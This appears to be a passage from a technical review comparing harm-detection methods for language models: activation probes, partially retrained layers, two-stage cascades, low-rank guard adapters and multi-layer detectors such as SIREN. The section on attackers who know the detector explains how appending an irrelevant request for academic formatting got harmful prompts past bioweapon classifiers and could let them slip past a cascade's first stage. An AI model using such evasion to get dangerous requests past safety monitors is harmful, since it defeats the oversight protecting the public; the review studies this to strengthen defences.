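The probes in the first two rows use the same weights, so the gap between them comes from pooling alone. Switching from the mean to the moving average took the probe from performing worse than the smallest language model to outperforming one that needs 20 times as much computation as the probe. The suffix probe did about as well as the moving-average probe but needs roughly 30 times the computation. The appended question may have had little to add with 70,000 training prompts, as Tillman and Mossing's results with different amounts of data suggest.

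Retraining one layer instead of using a linear probe brought a further large improvement. Cunningham and colleagues write in their summary that the one-layer classifier outperforms the 25% model, but in their detailed discussion they call the two similar. "Similar" is the safer description, since there were only three runs per classifier.

The comparison may favor the retrained layer for two reasons. First, the layer belongs to the post-trained version of the large model, which had additional training to be helpful, honest and harmless, whereas the 25% model started as a base model. Some of the layer's performance could therefore come from that training and not from the large model's size. Second, the smaller models could probably improve with more pretraining or with *distillation*, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that either could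 make small models the better choice.

Surprisingly, retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers did not clearly improve on retraining one, though a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 0.008, so a true gain of 0.01 would be hard to distinguish from noise. A large benefit is unlikely because the one-layer classifier already performed almost as well as the fully retrained model.

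For this task, then, a developer can train a good detector from the last layer upward. The retrained attention step can collect evidence that much earlier layers left at any token, so this result does not show that harmfulness is computed in the last layer. It also does not show how a detector would perform if it branched off halfway through the model and did not use the later layers. The Claude results suggest that Wang and colleagues' last-layer probes may have failed on unfamiliar datasets more because of narrow training data than because of the choice of layer.

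### High validation loss, good generalization

Developers usually compare classifiers during training by their *validation loss*, the average error on prompts that the classifier has not yet trained on. Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss over the last 100 training steps, which covered 3,200 prompts new to the classifiers. The partially retrained classifiers had much higher losses than fully trained models with the same test performance. Their losses resembled those of much smaller models that did far worse on the test set, so developers relying on validation loss would have underestimated them.

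Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the validation and test prompts. The validation prompts come from the same synthetic source as the training prompts, while the test set contains new transformations and attacks by people. They suggest that a classifier built on a larger model generalizes better to unfamiliar prompts, and that the loss on familiar prompts does not reflect this.

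Bricken and colleagues, working with a similar dataset, examined which components of the activations their bioweapon classifiers relied on. One important component responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count and italic headings, and the classifiers treated it as a sign of harmlessness, which was usually correct in the synthetic data. When the researchers removed the component and retrained, performance fell on most of the synthetic test sets but stayed about the same on prompts written by people. A fully trainable small model can lower its loss by learning many such regularities. A classifier that can change only one layer may learn fewer, and so have a higher loss without being any worse on real attacks. Nobody has checked whether this happened in the Claude classifiers.

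Part of the discrepancy may also come from the measures used. The loss depends on how confident a classifier is, while log-space AUROC depends only on how it ranks the prompts. Suppose one classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct answer for every prompt, and another assigns 0.6. Both rank every harmful prompt above every harmless one, so both have a perfect AUROC, but their losses are −ln 0.9 = 0.11 and −ln 0.6 = 0.51. Measuring log-space AUROC on the validation prompts would show how much of the discrepancy this explains.

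In either case, a developer who chose among these classifiers by validation loss would pick small models over the partially retrained ones, even though the small models use more compute and miss more harmful prompts. Choosing correctly requires test prompts from a different source than the training data.

### Probes and text classifiers on other models

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment because they don't have access to Claude's activations, but similar comparisons exist for open models. None of them includes a partially retrained classifier, so they only provide evidence about how probes rank against separate language models.

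McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes conversations, meaning those that could lead to significant harm. These include requests for medical advice as well as malicious requests. The best probes matched fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, or 11% to 17% of the size of the guarded model. This is somewhat better than the Claude probes, which matched models 2% to 9% of the size of the guarded model. At a 1% false positive rate, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language model caught 55%.

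*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) tested probes that read layer 48 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to detect harmful responses. Their AUROC was 0.965 to 0.982, compared with 0.995 for a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. The gap was wider at strict thresholds. With thresholds chosen to flag 1% of harmless responses in a separate sample, the mean probe caught 89.6% of harmful responses in the test and flagged 3.9% of harmless ones, while the fine-tuned model caught 92.8% and flagged 0.2%.

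The probes did better than the fine-tuned model at scoring unfinished responses. A probe that averaged over a moving window caught 91.3% of harmful responses and raised false alarms on 1.7% of harmless ones. The fine-tuned model caught 57.5%, with false alarms on 16.3%. A guard model designed for unfinished text caught 94.8%, with false alarms on 5.8%, so the fine-tuned model's weakness doesn't apply to all classifiers that read text.

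These studies support the Claude finding that a probe can compete with a language model a small fraction of the guarded model's size, and that a larger fine-tuned model does better. Their results on pooling differ from Claude's. The mean probe was the weakest detector on Claude but one of the best on Llama, and it had the highest AUROC of the four probes on Qwen. McKenzie and colleagues attribute their result to the label, since whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on its whole content. A jailbreak may instead hide one dangerous sentence in a long harmless text. Their last-token probe did poorly, but they had not appended a question for the model to answer at that token, so this is not evidence against suffix probes.

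### The cost of a two-stage cascade

A fully retrained copy of the guarded model was the best detector, but running it on every prompt would double the computation. In a two-stage cascade, a cheap detector screens all prompts and sends only those above a threshold to the expensive one. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost as

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f · cost of stage 2,

where f is the share of harmless prompts that stage 1 passes on. Harmful prompts are so rare in ordinary traffic that they hardly affect the total. With the moving-average probe as stage 1, the fully retrained model as stage 2 and f = 5%, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1% of the guarded model's cost. A share of this size is realistic. In the cascade that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested on production traffic, a later probe that reads all layers passed on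 about 5.5%.

The formula also gives the largest share of harmless prompts that each first-stage detector could pass on within a total compute budget of 5% or 10%, as shown in the table.

| First stage | Own cost | Share passed on at 5% total | Share passed on at 10% total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| Small model | 2% | 3% | 8% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | 2% | 7% |
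| Last layer retrained | 4.25% | 0.75% | 5.75% |
| Medium model | 9% | Over budget | 1% |

When only a very small share of prompts goes on to stage 2, stage 1 decides almost every case itself, and many harmful prompts never reach the better detector. This is why the moving-average probe was the best first stage for budgets below 5%, even though the retrained layer is more accurate. With larger budgets, the retrained layer generally did better. With either as the first stage, classification took less than a tenth of the full classifier's compute, without a significant loss in performance. Both also beat the smaller language models as first stages across the range of compute budgets.

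Some cascades slightly outperformed their second-stage classifier running alone, even though the first-stage detector was weaker. A cascade flags a prompt only if both stages do, so the first stage can remove the second's false positives as well as its correct detections. Suppose the second stage alone would flag 1% of harmless prompts, and the first stage passes 5% of harmless prompts on to it. If their errors are unrelated, the cascade flags only 0.05 × 1% = 0.05% of harmless prompts. If they err on the same prompts, it still flags 1%. Cunningham and colleagues think their detectors' errors differed enough for the removed false positives to outweigh the lost detections.

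Their cascade discards the first score when it sends a prompt to the second stage, and it treats all other prompts as harmless. McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the prompts with scores nearest the probe's median to a language model and averaged the two scores. The combination outperformed either detector alone for every language model except the one that needed the most compute. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model as the second stage, sending it 40% of the prompts worked as well as sending it all of them.

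### Attackers who know the detector

None of the Claude detectors faced an attacker trying to defeat it. The red-teamers attacked Claude 3.5 models protected by separately trained text classifiers, and did not know about the probes or retrained layers. Their successful prompts may therefore be harder to detect for text classifiers, like the smaller baselines, than for detectors that use activations. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the ranking could change under direct attack. A probe is part of the model the attacker is manipulating, so a prompt that disrupts the model's processing might also disrupt the probe.

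A cascade is also vulnerable because a prompt that scores low in the first stage never reaches the second. Bricken and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows what a probe has learned may need only a short addition to get a harmful prompt past it. They separately appended each of three short requests for academic formatting to 300 harmful prompts that their bioweapon classifiers had detected with high confidence. The classifiers, including those that used ordinary activations, then rated almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. Appending thanks for the model's help, which the researchers chose by looking at the ordinary probe's largest weights, had far less effect.

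These early experiments used their own training data, so the same phrases may not work on the later detectors. But the attack required only an irrelevant phrase that the training data had linked to harmless prompts, not a better disguise for the dangerous request. If a first-stage probe had the same weakness, adding a request for 2,000 words with references could stop a dangerous prompt from reaching the second stage, even if that stage made no errors.

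## Why retraining few layers can generalize as well as retraining all

A fully retrained detector can represent everything that a detector with one retrained layer can, and far more, but on the Claude models it was only slightly better. Two papers from 2022 help explain why retraining fewer layers need not hurt and can even help. Their theory covers very small networks and their experiments use image classifiers, and neither paper tests harm detectors.

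### How full fine-tuning can distort features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) split a network into a linear output layer, called the *head*, and the layers below it. The lower layers turn the input into activations called *features*, and the head turns the features into an answer. Linear probing trains only the head, while full fine-tuning trains both parts, usually starting from a randomly initialized head.

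The argument is easiest to follow in a network with two linear layers, whose output is v·(Bx). The matrix B computes features from the input x, and v is the head. With squared error, each training example changes B by a multiple of

v · (correct output − actual output) · xᵀ.

Every change to B is therefore a combination of training inputs, so the features of a new input perpendicular to all of them do not change. The features of the training inputs do change, and the head adjusts to them. The adjusted head is then poorly suited to the new input's unchanged features. Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion*.

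Suppose the input has two coordinates, the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained features are B = (1, 1). These features are perfect, and the correct head is v = 1. In the training data x₂ is always 0, and we can take x₁ = 1, so the loss is (vB₁ − 1)². Training v alone gives v = 1, which is also correct when x₂ is not 0.

Now train v and B together from v = 0 by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

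dv/dt = 2(1 − vB₁)B₁, dB₁/dt = 2(1 − vB₁)v, dB₂/dt = 0.

Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by B₁ makes their right-hand sides equal, so B₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1. Training ends when vB₁ = 1. Substituting v = 1/B₁ into B₁² − v² = 1 gives B₁⁴ − B₁² − 1 = 0, so B₁² = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618. Training therefore ends at B ≈ (1.272, 1) and v ≈ 0.786.

| Training | v | B | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
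|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head alone | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Both, from v = 0 | 0.786 | (1.272, 1) | 1 | 0.786 |
| Both, from v = 0.9 | 0.954 | (1.049, 1) | 1 | 0.954 |

All three networks fit the training data perfectly, but the second is 21% too low on the coordinate that never varied. Early stopping would not help, because v rises from 0 toward 0.786, so stopping sooner would leave it further from 1.

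The last row suggests a remedy, since the features move less when the head starts closer to its correct value. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend training the head first and then the whole network. In this example, the second stage would change nothing because the head alone already fits the data.

Their proof that the frozen network does better on unfamiliar inputs assumes that the pretrained features are good and that the training inputs span more directions than there are features. Many harm probes violate the second assumption. Wang and colleagues trained probes on at most 1,000 prompts, although the activations had thousands of entries, and the probes failed on new datasets. Many different heads fit such data, and freezing the features does not determine which one training finds. The 70,000 prompts used for the Claude detectors come closer to meeting the second assumption.

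### Results on image classifiers

Kumar and colleagues tested the prediction on ten image datasets that differ from the training data. For example, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs and paintings. They chose each method's learning rate using data similar to the training data. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
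| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training only the head beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten unfamiliar datasets. The other two were close replicas of the training data. Three of those eight datasets account for most of the average gap, with differences of 18 to 24 percentage points. The differences on the other five were 3 to 6 points.

The quality of the pretrained features mattered too. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning reached 71% accuracy on unfamiliar animal images, while training only the head reached 66%. Freezing the pretrained layers therefore probably won't help when the guarded model represents the relevant requests badly.

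On the same animal dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features by an average of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. Features of familiar images moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small, so real networks are far from the idealized case in which unfamiliar features stay still. Training the head first reduced both movements by a factor of nearly 20, which is stronger support for the remedy.

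*Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) describes several other methods with the same goal, including averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights and penalizing the distance between them.

### Retraining the layers that match the shift

The second account applies when a developer already has some labeled examples of the new data. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on a large dataset and then adapted them to a small one. They retrained one block of layers at a time while freezing the others, which they call *surgical fine-tuning*, and compared the results with retraining all the layers.

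The best block to retrain depended on what had changed. In an *input-level shift*, such as blur or noise, the images look different but show the same things. In a *feature-level shift*, the classes stay the same but contain new members, such as different vegetables. In an *output-level shift*, the relation between features and labels changes. In CIFAR-Flip, for example, each label y becomes 9 − y.

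| Shift | Best block | Dataset | Best block's accuracy | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | First | CIFAR-C | 82.8% | 79.9% |
| | | ImageNet-C | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Feature | Middle | Living-17 | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| | | Entity-30 | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| Output | Last layer | CIFAR-Flip | 93.8% | 85.9% |
| | | Waterbirds | 89.9% | 88.0% |
| | | CelebA | 86.2% | 82.2% |

Some of these gains, such as the one on Living-17, are within the noise. The advantage also shrinks with more new data, because full fine-tuning then overfits less.

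A two-layer network shows why it matters which layer is retrained. If the inputs change from x to x′ = Ax for an invertible matrix A, a retrained first layer can undo the change by applying the inverse of A. Retraining only the last layer may not work, because the old first layer may discard information needed to predict the labels. If the labels change from y to t·y instead, multiplying the last layer's weights by t is enough.

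Retraining only the wrong block can be much worse than retraining everything. When Lee and colleagues added noise to the weights of a network's first block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5%. Retraining all layers gave 87.8%, and retraining only the last layer gave 33.7%. To avoid testing every block, they tried scaling each layer's learning rate by the size of its gradient relative to its weights. This method matched or beat ordinary full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, but was usually worse than retraining the best single block.

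A similar method has worked for language models that classify text. *Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction* (2025) uses gradients to choose which layers to fine-tune for predicting why a writer revised a passage. This sometimes works better than fine-tuning every layer.

### Low-rank adapters on a shared model

Most recent comparisons of partial and full retraining for guard models don't freeze whole layers. They use low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds a trainable correction,

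W′ = W + c·PQ,

where c is a constant, P has only r columns and Q only r rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and r = 16, the correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The adapters usually sit in every layer, so this method trains few numbers but can still change the features at every depth.

One copy of the model can serve several purposes, each with its own small adapter. In *LoRA-Guard*, Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024) attached adapters and a new output head to Llama chat models. The model scores text for harm when the adapters are switched on and is exactly the original chat model when they are off. The guard adds 3 to 10 million parameters, compared with 1 to 8 billion for a separate Llama Guard 3. They report that the adapters worked better than training only an output head.

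This saves memory but not computation. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* that the adapters change all the intermediate activations, so the detector has to run the whole model again. A detector made by retraining only the top layer has more trainable parameters but needs little extra computation. Adapters may be the better choice for a phone with little memory, while the retrained top layer is probably better for a service that screens every request.

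### Tests on safety classifiers

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) make the most careful of these comparisons in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*. They trained models with 400 million parameters to label prompts as safe or unsafe, using 29,095 prompts from the Aegis 2.0 dataset. Their main test ran each method 15 times on an encoder, a model in which every token can attend to the whole prompt. Except in its last column, the table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe prompts. The bottom row shows a model with 8 billion parameters that received instructions but no training for the task.

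| Detector | Aegis 2.0 | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, low-rank adapters | 82.6% | 63.8% | 79.1% | 37.9% |
| Encoder, full fine-tuning | 84.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 27.1% |
| Untrained 8B model | 76.8% | 77.7% | 80.2% | 2.6% |

These results use learning rates taken from earlier work. The researchers then searched for the best rate for each method on separate validation data and repeated the Aegis test. The adapters scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, so the original gap came from a learning rate that was four times too high for the adapters. The same problem could have affected Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of different numbers of retrained layers.

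Full fine-tuning also did better on the three unfamiliar datasets, the opposite of what feature distortion would lead us to expect. But those scores come from the original learning rates, so they are weak evidence about well-tuned adapters. The adapters also changed all 28 layers and started with a random head, so they could distort features too. The experiment did not include a run that trained only the head on a frozen network, or one that trained the head first.

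Changing what the model was trained to write made a larger difference. Alderete and colleagues also trained a decoder, which generates text, to give a verdict followed by a one-sentence reason. With adapters, this raised its accuracy on Aegis from 78.7% to 82.7% and cut the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts it flagged from 66.0% to 29.1%. Because the reason comes after the verdict, it can't influence the verdict at test time. Training the decoder to write a fixed sentence of similar length instead of the reason did not improve accuracy on Aegis.

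The untrained 8B model did much better on jailbreaks and hard negatives than any of the trained models. It is about 20 times larger and comes from a different family, so distorted features may not explain the difference.

Krishna and colleagues trained detectors on the activations of four frozen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and compared them with copies of the same models fine-tuned with adapters. On prompts from Aegis 2.0, linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.92, and the fine-tuned copies reached 0.90 to 0.94. A small side network that takes the frozen activations as input reached 0.93 to 0.94 with less than 1% added computation.

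On the harder task of detecting hallucinations in summaries, the linear probes scored 0.62 to 0.83, while the side network scored 0.88 to 0.90 and the fine-tuned copies 0.88 to 0.93. So a frozen model can contain the needed information in a form that a linear head can't use, and retraining the top layer might make it usable. But the training and test examples came from the same datasets, so these results don't show which detector generalizes best.

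Results on forgetting fit the 2022 papers better. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updates a guard model to recognize ten new attacks. Adapters and full fine-tuning both reached a median defense success rate of 100%, but the median F1 score on familiar prompts was then 85% with adapters and 80% with full fine-tuning. Training fewer parameters preserved more of what the guard had learned, though adapters again limit the size of the change rather than which layers change.

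### What the two accounts predict for harm detection

If full retraining distorts a model's features, it should do best on prompts like the training data and may fall behind on very different ones. The Claude results only partly match this: the partially retrained classifiers did better on red-team attacks than expected from their validation loss, but the fully retrained one still had the highest test score. Full retraining may have distorted the Claude classifiers' features less because they did not need a randomly initialized head. They answered a written question about harm, which a chat model can often do without further training. Comparing classifiers that start with a random head, a pretrained head, and a head trained before the other layers would test this explanation.

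The predictions from surgical fine-tuning are more speculative because they depend on an analogy between images and requests. None of the guard-model studies above retrains one block at a time on each kind of shift.

| Change in the requests | Similar image shift | Layers to retrain, by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphers, unfamiliar languages | Input | Early |
| New kinds of weapon or fraud | Feature | Middle |
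| New policy on what counts as harmful | Output | Last layer or head |

Ciphers and unfamiliar languages change a request's form but not its meaning. Balani and Panda found that a probe trained on English fell to an AUROC of about 0.55 on hard Amharic prompts. If the cause is that early layers fail to process Amharic properly, a new probe at the top would help little, and retraining early layers should help more. A researcher could test this by retraining the first, middle and last blocks separately on a few hundred Amharic prompts. *IndicGuard* (2026) adapts a guard to Indian languages, but it places adapters in both the attention and MLP parts of the language model, so it doesn't isolate the early layers.

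*Gamma-Guard* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. It traces guard models' failures on adversarial prompts to changes that start in the embedding layer, where the model looks up each token's vector, and spread upward. Adding small adapters after that layer and at intervals above it raised accuracy on adversarial prompts from below 5% to 95%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary data by 8 percentage points. The gains persisted when the researchers moved the adapters to other layers, which suggests that the repair doesn't have to happen early.

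The analogy is also weaker for ciphers than for blurred photographs. In a fixed code where "flower" always means "bomb", new early layers could map the word back. But most real users who write "flower" mean flowers, so the detector needs the surrounding context, which later layers may supply better. Retraining early layers would also make the detector take more compute to run, since it could no longer reuse the guarded model's activations. And a developer can retrain them only after collecting labeled examples, so this can't protect against a cipher's first use.

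Retraining only a few layers is more promising when a policy changes. If a company starts to allow detailed questions about drug doses, the requests stay the same and only some labels change. A new probe or last layer should be enough if the activations already distinguish the requests that the new policy treats differently. Schwarz's matched pairs offer some support, because training new probes on them greatly improved the separation of harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic, although word counts did almost as well.

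Elesedy and colleagues ran into a shift of this kind. Their guards, trained on BeaverTails, flagged about half of the harmless prompts in OpenAI's moderation dataset, compared with 17% for Llama Guard 3 8B. The researchers suspect that the BeaverTails labels set a low threshold for unsafe text. If so, retraining only the guard's output head on a few hundred prompts with the new labels should remove many of the false positives without lowering the share of harmful prompts it catches. If that failed but retraining the adapters worked, the problem would lie in the features as well as the labels.

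## Detectors built from all layers against fully fine-tuned guard models

Like Sentinel, a detector called SIREN combines several layers of a frozen model. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with guard models fine-tuned from the same underlying models. SIREN had the higher average score in all four comparisons. But its training data also matched the tests, so the number of layers it reads may explain only part of its lead.

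### How SIREN combines layers

SIREN averages each layer's activations over all tokens of a text. Jiao and colleagues then train a linear probe on each layer's averages, with an *L1 penalty* on the absolute size of each weight that pushes most weights to zero or close to it. They rank the entries of the activation by absolute weight and keep the smallest set that holds more than a chosen share of the total absolute weight, usually 60% to 90%. If four entries held 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% of the total, a 60% threshold would keep the first two.

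Each layer also gets a weight based on its probe's F1 score, F(ℓ), on validation data:

α(ℓ) = (F(ℓ) − F_min) / (F_max − F_min),

where F_min and F_max are the lowest and highest scores of any layer. The table applies the formula to two invented models with three layers each.

| Layer | F1, uneven model | Weight | F1, flat model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0 | 78.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 79 | 1 | 79.0 | 1 |
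| 3 | 76 | 0.67 | 78.7 | 0.70 |

SIREN multiplies the kept entries of each layer by that layer's weight and joins them into one vector. A neural network with two or three hidden layers then classifies the vector as harmful or safe.

The worst layer always drops out, because its weight is 0. In the flat model the layers are almost equally good, yet they get nearly the same weights as in the uneven one, so noise in the validation scores can determine which layers get the most weight. The weights also reflect how well each layer does alone, which may differ from what it adds to the others. The network can partly correct for this by rescaling any entry whose weight is not 0.

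### Results on seven benchmarks

Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on 236,528 examples from seven safety benchmarks and tested it on the same benchmarks. They report *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and safe texts.

| Benchmark | SIREN on Qwen3-4B | Qwen3Guard-4B | SIREN on Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaGuard3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 83.5 | **84.9** | **83.1** | 72.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | **91.2** | 78.3 | **92.0** | 85.3 |
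| Aegis | **82.9** | 78.2 | **82.9** | 67.1 |
| Aegis 2.0 | **83.4** | 82.5 | **82.9** | 78.0 |
| WildGuard | 88.3 | **90.6** | **86.7** | 81.3 |
| SafeRLHF | **93.2** | 89.2 | **92.5** | 86.2 |
| BeaverTails | **84.3** | 80.1 | **83.8** | 68.8 |
| Average | **86.7** | 83.4 | **86.3** | 77.0 |

On smaller models, SIREN averaged 85.6 compared with 81.7 for Qwen3Guard-0.6B, and 85.7 compared with 70.7 for LlamaGuard3-1B. Qwen3Guard scored higher than SIREN on ToxicChat and WildGuard at both sizes. On Qwen3-4B, SIREN has about 14 million trained parameters, while fine-tuning the guard model changes all 4 billion.

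The OpenAI Moderation benchmark accounts for about half of SIREN's lead over Qwen3Guard-4B. Without it, the lead shrinks from 3.3 points to 1.7. SIREN's training data included 1,344 examples from this benchmark, exactly 80% of the 1,680 prompts that other researchers use as a test set. Even if Jiao and colleagues tested only on the remaining 336 prompts, SIREN had learned how this dataset's annotators distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

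Macro F1 can also differ a lot from the F1 for harmful texts alone, which most related studies report. Suppose a test set has 360 harmful prompts and 2,500 harmless ones, roughly as in ToxicChat. A detector that catches 288 of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 72 harmless ones has an F1 of 80 on harmful prompts but a macro F1 of almost 89.

### Depth, training data and labeling policy

Jiao and colleagues used the guard models as released, so their comparison with SIREN changes several things at once. SIREN reads more layers, but it was also trained on the benchmarks' training data.

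Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, measured how much the same detector improves when its training data matches the benchmark. Their Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM) also reads several layers of a frozen model. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its F1 on ToxicChat was 69.2 after training on WildGuardMix and 83.7 after training on ToxicChat itself. Training on Aegis raised its F1 there from 85.1 to 90.1. Both gains are larger than SIREN's average lead over Qwen3Guard-4B.

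Part of this effect comes from disagreement about what counts as harmful. The Qwen Team trained its guard models on more than 1.19 million examples labeled under its own policy (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). The policy has a third label, "controversial", for texts whose harmfulness depends on the context. Operators can count these texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The table shows the 4-billion-parameter guard's F1 on harmful prompts in each mode.

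| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 90.8 | 76.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.3 | 80.7 |
| ToxicChat | 69.5 | 82.8 |

The model is identical in both modes, so these 12 to 15 point differences come entirely from how each mode handles borderline cases. Neither mode suits all three benchmarks, whereas SIREN could learn each benchmark's policy from its labels.

SIREN's precision and recall were similar to each other on every benchmark, while those of the guard models often diverged. For example, Qwen3Guard-0.6B had a recall of 95% on SafeRLHF and 63% on Aegis. SIREN's training on every benchmark's labels could explain the difference, because it balances the two kinds of error on each benchmark. This explanation is simpler than Jiao and colleagues' suggestion that general-purpose models acquire a consistent concept of harm during pretraining.

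Training SIREN on the guard models' own activations raised average macro F1 from 83.4 to 87.6 for Qwen3Guard-4B and from 77.0 to 87.1 for LlamaGuard3-8B, slightly above SIREN's scores on the ordinary models. After safety fine-tuning, the guards' activations therefore still contained the information needed to do better on these benchmarks. The experiment doesn't isolate the value of extra layers, because the new classifier used both more layers and new training labels.

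*Think*, a benchmark that SIREN had not trained on, provides better evidence. It contains reasoning traces and answers from three reasoning models, which the Qwen Team labeled by hand. SIREN outperformed the guard models on the output of all three, with an average F1 improvement of 11.2% in the 8-billion-parameter comparison. It beat Qwen3Guard even though Qwen3Guard's training data included reasoning traces. However, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* states that Think's prompts come from the BeaverTails test set, and SIREN had trained on other BeaverTails examples, so the format was new to it but the topics were familiar.

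SIREN also caught more harmful traces before they were complete than Qwen3Guard-Stream did, the version of Qwen3Guard built for unfinished text. The test used only harmful traces, so it does not show how many harmless ones SIREN would flag.

### Comparisons with matched training data

A clean comparison would use one model and one set of labeled examples. Researchers would train one classifier on the best single layer, train another of the same kind on several layers, and fully fine-tune a copy of the model, tuning the learning rate for each. They would then test all three at the same false positive rate on datasets not used in training.

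MLPM's average F1 was about 10 points lower on the base versions of Llama, Mistral and OLMo2 than on the instruction-tuned ones. Comparing a detector built on a base model with one built on a chat model could therefore easily hide the effect of depth.

WildGuard, a guard model fine-tuned from Mistral 7B on WildGuardMix, allows a closer comparison because Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained MLPM on the same dataset, using the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. Across eight test sets, MLPM had an average F1 of 87.6 and WildGuard 88.9. WildGuard scored higher on six sets and tied on one. Replacing Mistral with OLMo2-7B raised MLPM's average to 90.2, above WildGuard's.

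In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) trained a probe that reads all tokens at all layers of Llama-3.2-3B, also using WildGuardMix. On that dataset's test set, the probe had an F1 of 88.6, against 88.9 for WildGuard. On ToxicChat, which neither detector was trained on, the probe scored 72.9 and WildGuard 70.8. They caution that the detectors compared on ToxicChat differ in architecture and training data.

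With similar training data, the frozen-model detectors performed about as well as a fully fine-tuned guard, a much smaller difference than SIREN's leads of 3 to 15 points. Their clearer advantage is in speed and memory use. In Meyoyan and Del Corro's timing test, the guarded model read a prompt and produced one token. Processing took 26 milliseconds without a detector, 40 with their most accurate probe and 100 with WildGuard. WildGuard also tripled peak memory use, to 21 gigabytes.

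### How much several layers add to one

The best single-layer probe on Qwen3-4B had an average macro F1 of about 79, and SIREN scored almost 8 points higher. The middle-layer probes performed best, ahead of the last-layer probe, so SIREN gave the middle layers the largest weights. But SIREN feeds its combined vector to a neural network, while the single-layer probes were linear, so some of the gain could come from that network.

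Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, come closest to the missing control. They trained a 12.6-million-parameter neural network on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, separately for each benchmark. Its F1 was 82.7 on BeaverTails and 83.5 on Aegis 2.0, compared with SIREN's macro F1 of 83.8 and 82.9 on the same model. The two kinds of F1 are not interchangeable, and the test examples may differ, but one layer was apparently enough to get close to SIREN on these two benchmarks.

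A neural network doesn't always help much, though. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues used one instead of logistic regression on the last layer, average F1 changed by between −0.4 and +0.9 points. A network may help SIREN more because the seven benchmarks follow different labeling policies. It can learn to recognize a benchmark's style and apply that benchmark's policy, which is harder with a single linear boundary.

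Jiao and colleagues' ablations test SIREN's layer weighting and entry selection, but not the benefit of reading many layers. Giving all layers equal weight lowered average macro F1 by 1.3 points on each of the two smallest models, with the largest losses on OpenAI Moderation (3.8 and 4.5 points). Both versions read every layer, so this comparison measures only the benefit of the weighting. Selecting entries made little difference to performance but made the detector much smaller. The best selection threshold beat using every entry by 0.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and by 0.1 on Llama-3.2-1B. On the Llama model, a detector using 571 of about 32,700 entries scored 84.0, compared with 85.7 using all of them.

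MLPM compares using one layer with using several more directly, because it applies the same method to each layer. It measures how far the last token's activation is from the average harmful and average harmless activations, using *Mahalanobis distance*, which corrects for the variation within each class. It then learns a weight for each layer, with an L1 penalty that removes many layers. Compared with the last layer alone, using several layers raised average F1 by 0.6 points on Qwen3-8B, 0.7 on OLMo2-7B, about 2 on Llama-8B and 3.4 on Mistral-7B. The distance measure mattered more, since replacing ordinary distance with Mahalanobis distance on the last layer alone gained 6 to 10 points.

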